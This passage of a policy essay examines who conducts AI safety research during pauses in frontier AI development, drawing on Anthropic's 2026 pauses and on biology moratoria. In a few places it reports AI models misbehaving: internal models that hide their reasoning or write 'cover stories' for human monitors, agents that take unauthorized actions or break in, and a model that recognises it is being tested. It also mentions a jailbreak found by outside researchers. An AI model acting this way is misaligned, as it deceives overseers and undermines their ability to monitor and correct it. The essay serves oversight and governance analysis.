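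Carmen Segarra's case a few years later raised the same concern. The New York Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy, and she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

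Individual cases cannot show how common the problem is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence by comparing federal and state regulators, who take turns examining many of the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Because they examine the same banks, consistent differences in their ratings are unlikely to come from the banks themselves. Federal regulators lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state regulators did. The researchers found little sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks, and concern for the local economy seemed to explain more of the difference.

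This is a warning for AI, because governments have a stake in the industry too. The British package that increased AISI's budget also included money to help British AI companies grow, and the White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. A regulator could be lenient for these reasons even if its staff had no friends at AI companies.

Supervisors also sometimes find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had seen important weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. An AI regulator could give a company a deadline to fix each serious problem, with its newest model automatically restricted if it missed the deadline. Unlike bank supervisors, the regulator's staff would not have to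 decide to impose the restriction, and they would need a reason to lift it.

Regulators have tried to keep examiners independent by rotating them and, at the OCC, by moving many of them out of the banks' buildings. An AI regulator could copy this by assigning licensed evaluators to companies for fixed terms and paying them from a levy on all developers. The companies would then have no say in who evaluated them next, and the evaluators could still publish their findings. Rotation requires enough qualified people, however, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until governments train or hire many more evaluators, the same few people would keep moving between these companies.

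## How different kinds of pause change who can do research

Governments may need years to train more evaluators, but the latest pause by a frontier developer may last only six weeks. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones.

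These are examples of a training pause, a release pause and a limit on using AI in AI research. The table compares them with a general halt, which no government has imposed.

| Kind of pause | What insiders have | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Their newest model, for longer | The newest released model, for longer |
| Release pause | New models | Older models, unless the developer invites them in |
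| Limit on AI in capability research | New models for safety work, and any computing power the limit frees | No change, unless the limit covers customers too |
| General halt | Existing models, with less money and perhaps fewer staff | Existing models, perhaps with fewer trade secrets in the way |

### More time with the same models

When a developer stops training, its newest model stays the newest for longer. This helps outside researchers because their results often come out late. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the models it had on July 15 and published the review sixteen weeks later, on November 5. By then Anthropic had newer models. During a training pause, a review that took as long could still describe the company's best model.

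Outsiders could catch up with a developer's staff if the developer paused training but kept releasing models. Suppose its public models are three months behind its internal ones and it stops training for six months. After three months it would have released everything it had, and outsiders could spend the other three studying the same models as its staff. Anthropic has paused both pretraining and general release, so most outsiders won't catch up this way.

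Anthropic's delay is also narrower than a full training pause. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, reports that smaller-scale research and development continues. Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Staff are also setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, fixing security flaws and cleaning the data and tasks used in training. Outsiders could check some of this work but could hardly do it for the company.

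The pause has greatly increased the number of insiders working on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people in capability research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved in earlier months. One hundred people working for six weeks would provide 600 person-weeks, about 20 times the time METR put into its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

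Much of that time will go to security instead of research, and an expert in pretraining may need months to become a good alignment researcher. But these experts know how the models were developed, which outsiders have to ask about. METR's embedded team has six people, so the measures have added far more safety workers from inside Anthropic than the company has admitted from outside.

### Who keeps access when releases stop

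Anthropic's chosen evaluators can still study its unreleased models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists only METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having employee-like access. Other outside researchers can keep using the models Anthropic already sells, but have no general way to access the unreleased ones.

The companies' own staff worry most about the newer models. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

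Anthropic's reason for the release pause, that its filters might fail to stop a criminal, applies mainly to the general public. A vetted safety researcher is a much smaller risk. Anthropic made this distinction in June, when it released Fable and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. It could offer some university groups similar access during the release pause, although METR's security incidents show that every additional organisation is another target for attackers.

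A release pause may also reduce what insiders can learn. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff tested it and strengthened their controls. This was probably prudent, but employees sometimes find problems in everyday use that formal tests miss, as OpenAI's staff did in July. Such discoveries are less likely when few employees can use the model.

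When a government stops a release, even the developer's own staff may lose access. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable from all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for every customer. The government reportedly acted after outside researchers, at Amazon, found a jailbreak for the model. The order shut out most other outside researchers, many of whom could have checked how serious the jailbreak was.

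Rules that give outsiders access before a release are of little use if the developer never releases the model. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government secure access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely to trusted partners. If a developer kept a model for its own staff, the 30 days might never begin. A rule that took effect when the developer first used a model internally would avoid this problem, and Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments at that point.

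A release pause could also become permanent. Mills reports a debate over whether companies should keep future frontier models internal and give the public only products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Permanent internal use would also leave the companies to decide which outsiders could ever study their best models.

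### Limits on using AI in AI research

A waiting period lets safety researchers examine a new model before developers use it to help build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day period includes ten working days, so METR's six embedded staff would have 60 person-days with the model if they received it on the first day. That is more than three times what the Hugging Face investigators had on site at OpenAI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would give them much longer.

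A waiting period alone frees little computing power, because capability researchers can keep working with the previous model. A cap on the computing power they use would free much more. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July. If the other 94 percent was mostly capability work, moving a tenth of it to safety would raise safety's share to about 15 percent. But a cap might not have this effect, because the company could use the freed chips to serve more customers unless the rules reserved some for safety. It could also keep all the safety computing power for its own staff.

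Such limits can also affect people they were not meant to restrict. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June, in its documentation for Fable 5, that the product would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. This could ruin an outside experiment, because a researcher might mistake the weaker model's results for Fable 5's. After complaints, Anthropic said it would make the switch visible. But safety research often involves training and modifying models, so a filter against capability research may still block some of it.

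Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. That doesn't follow, because a rival could advance the frontier by using the model to overtake its maker. For safety research, though, Howard's rule has an advantage over Anthropic's original filter, because it restricts the company with the most influence over the frontier but not outside researchers.

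### A general halt

If every developer had to stop training frontier models, none could immediately use a rival's training methods. Companies would then have weaker commercial reasons to hide those methods from outside researchers. But the methods would still be valuable if companies expected to resume training, so companies would probably share less during a halt they thought would last a year than during one they thought was permanent.

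Security would still be a reason for secrecy, perhaps a stronger one than before. In the 2023 debate summarised by Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose predicted that developers in countries that joined a halt would secretly train models on computers abroad, while other countries tried to leap ahead. Published training methods would help both groups, so governments might restrict information that companies were now willing to share. Incident records, internal test results and evidence about whether staff followed safety rules would be easier to share, since they rarely reveal how to build a stronger model.

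A halt would also threaten the revenue that pays for developers' own research. Under the version discussed in 2023, companies could keep selling existing models and find new uses for them, so their income would not stop at once. But investors who had bought shares expecting rapid growth might pull out. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. If its safety work uses roughly $200 million of computing power a quarter, a small part of the $81 billion would cover that for years. Whether the company spent the money this way would depend on its shareholders and on how much it had already promised to suppliers.

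Researchers who had trained frontier models could strengthen outside work by leaving the companies for universities or government institutes, which now lack their knowledge. They would need salaries and computing power, which the halt itself would not provide. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies in countries outside the halt, possibly without leaving home.

### How much time Anthropic's measures buy

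The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, has modelled how far the measures would delay dangerous AI. For the six-week delay to pretraining, Lifland gives a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The group estimated the effect of waiting periods on two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
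|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has so far called the rule an experiment. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

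The six-week delay has so little effect in the model largely because research continues in the meantime. Staff can improve their methods in December and use them when pretraining starts in January. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks may use up much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous system.

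The estimated benefits are also uneven. Anthropic's reassigned staff can spend six weeks on safety, while an outside researcher with no access to Anthropic gains, by the model's median estimate, two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. A long waiting period would help that researcher much more, even if Anthropic moved nobody to safety work.

### What outsiders can finish in six weeks

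An outside assessment needs time for contracts, onboarding and redaction as well as the work itself. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. Apollo plans to spend four months at OpenAI and Transluce six weeks. None of these would fit in a six-week pause once contracts, onboarding and redaction are included.

The events of autumn 2026 suggest how long those stages take. Amodei promised employee-like access on September 12, and almost five weeks later, on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR that access. This was a quick start because METR had been working with the company since August. OpenAI announced its agreements more than nine weeks after Altman's promise. METR published its assessment one week after finishing the work.

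Suppose, then, that contracts and onboarding take five weeks if negotiations start when the pause does, and one week if the parties have already agreed the terms. Redaction takes another week in either case. With terms agreed in advance, an assessment like Transluce's would need eight weeks, METR's 13 and Apollo's about 19. Negotiating first would add four weeks to each. The table uses the same assumptions to show how much working time a pause leaves for outsiders:

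| Length of pause | Weeks of work if terms are agreed before | Weeks of work if talks start with the pause | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4 | 0 | One narrow investigation or a retest of one safety claim, but only with prior agreement |
| One year | 50 | 46 | Three or four assessments as long as METR's, one after another |
| Ten years | 518 | 514 | Training new researchers, and following a theory through many experiments |

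The earlier agreement is decisive in a six-week pause, but in a ten-year pause it changes the working time by less than 1 percent. People who expect a long pause can reasonably leave the contracts until later, while those planning for a short one need to have them ready before it starts. Waiting periods also matter more in a short pause. Transluce's eight weeks would just fit into 60 days, while METR's 13 weeks would run one day past a 90-day limit.

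Outsiders can work faster when a company wants their help urgently. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators published their report just over five weeks later, on August 26, but they had only one event to investigate.

Some outside work can finish after a pause ends. A study of how deception develops in training would still be useful in February if Anthropic resumed in January. Timing matters most for findings that should influence the decision to resume. Evaluators could save the last week by briefing the company privately before they published, but the public would then learn the result only after the company had decided.

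### Why access is worth more when agreed in advance

Once a pause has begun, outside researchers have more reason to hurry than the company does. If they have only four weeks for their work, each week spent discussing a contract uses up a quarter of that time. The company loses little by waiting, and can effectively refuse a request by delaying its answer. Its lawyers and security staff may also be busy with whatever caused the pause.

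A pause to improve security makes it even harder to give outsiders new access. Fortune (2026) reports that during an earlier slowdown, Anthropic blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The current delay is partly meant to protect the next model's weights. Good security often means giving fewer people access and allowing fewer connections, so outsiders who arrive during this work will be asking for an exception to rules that staff have just written.

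The drawback of settling terms early is that nobody knows what a future pause will be about. A contract to test for biological dangers would help little if the company paused after a break-in by its own agents. An advance agreement could settle who may enter, what records they may request and how redaction works, but leave the research questions open. The company could also vet the outside staff and issue their equipment beforehand.

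The agreement would need a clear starting point too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. He wanted companies to use the extra time for serious preventative controls. Predictability would also help outside researchers, who could reserve staff and computing power for a known date.

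### The case for pausing late

Supporters of a "surgical" pause in the 2023 debate wanted to pause development just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the best models to study. They also wanted the pause to last almost as long as the lead over less careful rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and stay ahead. A leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement, but only while its lead lasted.

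Those leads are now short. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a single company's lead over its American rivals is usually no more than a few months. A late pause by one company might therefore last three months. On the assumptions above, outsiders would have about eleven weeks to work if terms were already agreed, or seven if they were not. The models would also be the most sensitive the company had built. A late pause favours insiders unless the company has prepared outsiders beforehand.

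Recognising the right moment is another problem. Supporters of a surgical pause admit that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close, or how large the lead is. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, even though METR had seen extensive private data. Outsiders who could use only released models would have had much less evidence. A company that planned to pause at the last safe moment would rely mainly on its own judgement of when that was.

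Advanced models may also be harder to study. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for human monitors. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, the value of waiting to pause rises at first, as models become able to misbehave in realistic ways, and falls once researchers can no longer tell what the models are doing. The best time to pause would then be earlier than the last moment before danger.

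One pause could also prepare outside researchers for the next. During the first, they could learn a company's systems, test the contracts and find out which records they need. If a short emergency pause followed a year later, the same people could start work almost at once.

### Staff inside a paused company

Pausing also requires the cooperation of employees who may not want it. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that capability researchers at companies trying to build human-level AI could be a serious obstacle. They often have high status in the company and can persuade colleagues to resist. They can also take valuable knowledge to a rival that has not paused, which would speed up the rival and weaken the company that acted responsibly. A company that expects this has a strong reason not to pause.

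The essay recommends giving staff early warning, keeping an up-to-date plan for new roles and offering unhappy employees paid leave, for several years if necessary. A reader added that companies should pay staff mainly in money, since shares in future profits would lose much of their value if capability work stopped. Someone in the discussion also suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if a pause began.

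So far, companies have moved staff more easily than the essay warned they might. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while pretraining researchers took on security and safeguards work. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November announcement, according to ABC News. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. These were partial slowdowns, and staff could expect the company to keep growing afterwards. A halt of several years would test their loyalty much more.

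Reassigned staff may also have reasons to end a pause too soon. In the earlier slowdown, each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This was better than returning on a fixed date, but staff who wanted their old jobs back had a reason to decide they had met the criteria. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the dozens of staff who moved in recent months will do safety work indefinitely. That largely removes this incentive, but they may still own shares in a company that earns more when it trains and sells new models.

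An embedded evaluator could check that a team had met the criteria before it returned to its usual work. This would take much less time than assessing the whole company, so it could fit into even a short pause. Outside researchers could also have pause roles. Each evaluator could have a named team ready to check a particular set of criteria on the day a company announced it was slowing down.

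## Who did the safety research in earlier scientific moratoria

The AI slowdowns of 2026 have been too short to show who studies the risks when research stops, but biology has a longer record. Between 1974 and 2017, biologists or the US government halted three lines of research that might have started an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, was involved in all three.

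| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Gain-of-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | July 1974 to February 1975 | January 2012 to January 2013 | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| **Who called it** | A committee of molecular biologists | 39 flu researchers | The White House |
| **Who studied the risk** | Biologists in the field; NIH virologists after the pause | Little new study; NIH drafted funding rules | Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor; then a government advisory board |
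| **Who paid** | Mainly NIH | NIH | NIH |
| **What ended it** | A vote of the biologists | The researchers' own announcement | New review rules at the health department |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

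In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who ran NIH during the controversy, describes how Berg's small committee met for one day in April 1974. In July it asked biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) or to other viral DNA.

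The people who called the pause also did most of the thinking about risk. Three working groups of specialists wrote reports for a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. NIH was the meeting's main funder, and Berg had the final say on whom to invite. About 150 scientists attended. On the last morning they voted that "the pause is over" and that work should continue with safeguards.

Most of these scientists knew a lot about genes but little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of gut infections at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, asked the plasmid group which of them had experience with germs that could cause an epidemic. They admitted that they had probably had too little. Anderson and a British colleague also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.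 The conference gave this evidence little weight, although it was some of the most useful on the risk and came from scientists at the edge of the field. Two years later, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ.

The pause produced few new measurements. As Fredrickson points out, biologists had put off the experiments that could have shown how dangerous the work was.

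### Arguments about independence

Critics immediately objected to scientists judging their own work. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included bacterial geneticists, told the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* argued that research directors dominated the process and called for five or ten years of slow work on limiting the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, opponents were also annoyed that David Hogness, who was copying fruit fly genes in bacteria, led the subcommittee drafting NIH's safety guidelines.

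The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would be regulating research that it also funded. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June 1976, before the agency had finished its environmental impact statement, because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed. His decision is roughly consistent with Chargaff's concern.

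LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, defended NIH's role in both funding and overseeing the research in the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir. He accepted that separating the two has theoretical advantages, but thought NIH had done reasonably well. The committee met in public and published its records, and researchers followed the guidelines because they could lose their grants. He estimated that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

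NIH's judgement also got a limited independent check in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for six months and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about the subject beforehand. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that they heard more than 75 hours of testimony and then recommended allowing the work under NIH's rules, with a few additions. The board had no stake in the research, but it did no experiments and so depended on the experts who testified.

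### The polyoma experiments

NIH's guidelines set four levels of containment, from P1, which required only an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

NIH virologists used P4 conditions to test one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus might infect an animal. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, into a weakened form of K-12. Mice that swallowed or were injected with the bacteria did not become infected. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports related tests of the viral DNA on its own. Injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at starting an infection than the whole virus, and animals that ate it did not become infected.

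The experiments were well chosen, because a virus that infects mice so readily should have revealed a danger if there was one. They covered only one virus and a weakened host, so they could not rule out every combination that worried people at Asilomar. NIH was also testing the safety of research it funded. But other laboratories with the necessary containment facilities could repeat the work, so people had less need to trust NIH.

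The first P4 laboratory for recombinant DNA research, at Fort Detrick, Maryland, did not open until 1978, three years after Asilomar, according to a history by NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out what the risks were.

NIH first relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, a year and a half after the Falmouth workshop and about three months before Israel and colleagues published their polyoma results. NIH staff may have known the results by then, but the case for relaxing the guidelines was already based partly on what bacteriologists knew about K-12. NIH then revised the rules roughly every three months. Talbot, an NIH official, says the agency's risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. NIH did not publish a plan for a full programme of such experiments until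 1979, five years after Berg's committee had asked for the hazards to be evaluated.

### Sixty days that became a year

The second pause concerned research on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such work for 60 days.

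*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the year of the pause. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, had first recommended publishing the two papers without certain details. In March it supported full publication instead, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. NIH drafted criteria for funding similar research and discussed them with flu researchers in December. The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013, and NIH issued its criteria a month later.

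Epstein's history mentions no new measurement of the risk during that year. The researchers had said the pause was meant to allow time to find the best solutions, but they and NIH spent it mostly arguing about policy. Nobody had committed to doing safety research, and the researchers who had stopped work decided for themselves when the pause had lasted long enough.

NIH again had two roles. The Intercept (2022) reports that NIH had funded both laboratories and oversees biosafety in the research it funds, and that it has a reputation for timid oversight. An NIH official said of the threat to end a grant, "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick." The 2013 criteria partly addressed this conflict by moving the final review from NIH to its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services. The decision still stayed within the same department as the funder.

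### The gain-of-function pause

In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved altered viruses, but they revived the argument. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic germs until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately.

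In October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread in mammals. People called these gain-of-function experiments, although biologists also use the term for many other experiments. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

This time NIH hired an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. The biosecurity board recommended what the firm should examine. According to *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the board's list included laboratory accidents, theft, harm to farm animals and the misuse of published results. Gryphon delivered its report in April 2016, eighteen months into the pause.

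Two of its staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later explained the report's limits in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017). NIH had wanted an estimate of the absolute risk of an accident, but so much data was missing that they could only compare one risk with another. A comparison can show that an experiment is ten times as dangerous as ordinary work, but whether that is acceptable depends on whether ordinary work causes an epidemic once in a thousand years or once in a billion.

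Human error was the largest part of the accident risk. In one scenario, Gryphon estimated that a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the fan was to fail. But the firm had to take most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. It found only one source with direct measurements from biological laboratories, and the study it cites for this is about bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. The United States also lacked a reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

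NIH had an interest in the answer, and it chose and paid the firm, which is a fair reason for doubt. But Ritterson and Casagrande called the state of knowledge "inexcusable" and criticised how little the government spent on biosafety research. They proposed spending at least $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. A firm like theirs might have won some of that money, so they had an interest too, but it gave them little reason to please NIH.

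### What the rules kept and dropped

The advisory board reported in May 2016, a month after Gryphon. It recommended extra review for any experiment likely to produce a germ that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whatever germ the researchers started with. The White House adopted that definition in January 2017, and the health department ended its own funding pause that December.

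It is hard to tell how much of this came from Gryphon's analysis. Epstein shows that the review process followed the 2013 bird flu criteria, which NIH had written before the pause began. The new definition was an improvement because it depended on how dangerous the result was, not on a list of viruses. But the White House loosened the board's version by exempting surveillance and vaccine work outright, whereas the board had said only that such work would generally not need review.

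Gryphon's main finding was that people cause most laboratory accidents. The recommendation that followed most directly was a national database of accidents and near misses, so that laboratories could learn from one another's mistakes. American airlines have had a no-fault system of this kind since the 1970s. Gryphon urged the board to recommend the database, and the board agreed, but the White House left it out of its guidance.

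The health department also reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said that their institutions did research that might create such germs. Either many of these respondents misunderstood the definition or the rules missed most of this research, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

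### Where the comparison with AI holds

A pause can forbid the experiments that would measure the danger. The 2025 and 2026 studies of sandbagging and reward-seeking both required researchers to train models, and a broad ban on training could easily have prohibited them. Whoever writes the rules for an AI pause should exempt risk experiments from the start and have secure facilities ready for them, so that researchers don't wait years for an equivalent of Fort Detrick.

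Missing data, which hampered Gryphon, is also a problem in AI. Developers hold most of the records of how AI systems have failed, and without those records an outside contractor can do little more than compare one model with another. Human error also contributed to several of the 2026 incidents, including a misconfigured test environment at a company working with Anthropic and a faulty prompt at the UK AI Security Institute. A shared, no-fault record of near misses would be as useful in AI as in biology, and developers could start one before any pause.

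The length of a pause does not predict how much safety research gets done. The bird flu researchers planned to pause for only slightly longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, and extending the pause to a year did not produce the missing measurements. Gryphon did its study because the government commissioned it.

### Where it fails

Biologists could usually get what they wanted to study. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH scientist, was reluctant to share hybrid viruses he thought might be hazardous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, listed the ways he could force Lewis to share them, and Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later made recipients sign an agreement acknowledging the hazards, but a number of them broke it. This loose control over the viruses was bad for safety but very good for outside research. If Watson had failed to get the samples, another laboratory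 might have made similar viruses itself.

A company keeps its frontier model secret, and an outsider it turns away could hardly afford to build a copy. Publication also differs, because in 2011 the biosecurity board could only advise two journals to leave out details, while Anthropic's contract let the company remove most of METR's best evidence. An AI pause modelled on Asilomar would therefore leave the risk studies to company staff unless its terms gave outsiders access to the models.

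Biological results also stay valid longer than results about AI models. The polyoma DNA that failed to infect mice in the 1970s would presumably fail today, but a finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor, so a single commissioned study of AI would go out of date much faster than Gryphon's. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which neither the virus nor the bacterium could do.

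The largest difference is who has power over the researchers. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the work. When Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA treatment on two patients without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised him through his grants. It had no such power over private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of them meant to close that gap, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The later rules on dangerous viruses also cover only government-funded research. The leading American AI developers are all private companies funded by investors and customers, so a government would need a law to decide who studies their models and could not rely on grant conditions as NIH did.

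## Proposals for organising research over a long slowdown

A law in one country would not be enough for a slowdown of several years, because developers elsewhere would catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task.

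Proposals for a longer slowdown therefore involve more companies or governments. The table compares five designs, including a pause by a single company.

| Design | Who does the safety research | Who sees the results | The public's part | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer spends its lead on safety | Its own staff | Whoever the company chooses | Almost none | A rival catches up |
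| Several developers under outside assessment | Company staff, with outsiders checking | Evaluators; the public gets redacted reports | Reading reports and pressing for laws | Companies withdraw, or evaluators miss the same problems |
| Joint international laboratory | Scientists the laboratory hires | Member governments | Only through governments | Members fall out, or nobody outside notices a mistake |
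| Open publication of frontier research | Anyone who can pay for computing power | Nearly everyone | Reading records and running experiments | A secret project uses the published methods |
| Treaty restricting dangerous research | Anyone, within limits; approved groups for larger work | An international body sees the sensitive results | Whistleblowing, and pressure on governments | A hidden project, or cheaper ways to train AI |

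### Pauses that companies run

A company that uses its lead over competitors to pause and work on safety can start at once, with its own experts and newest models. But the pause lasts only months, even if several leading companies pool their leads, as in the plan Alexander criticises. Such a pause could still begin a longer slowdown if governments used those months to negotiate one.

Outside assessment can continue for years because companies keep developing and selling models while evaluators check them. Amodei's proposals come closest to this design. A law could stop companies from withdrawing, but it could not by itself stop a small group of evaluators from overlooking the same problems year after year.

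### A joint international laboratory

Governments could instead move frontier research into one international laboratory and ban it elsewhere. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a laboratory in 2023. According to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), they hoped the world would share the benefits of safe AI, while far more powerful systems would be put off until experts and policymakers were confident about them.

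Such a laboratory would end the race between its members. It could also hire safety researchers from universities and nonprofits who now have no access to frontier models. But everyone would depend on one institution. Its teams would probably share tools and assumptions, so they might miss the same flaws, and outsiders could check their work only if the laboratory allowed it. If the members fell out, their scientists would go home knowing how to build the world's most advanced models.

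Scher and colleagues do not think a joint project would be safe to start now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align superintelligence. But they list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending a halt, so a joint laboratory could come after a treaty.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for open research is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It presents a recommendation, Plan A, as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

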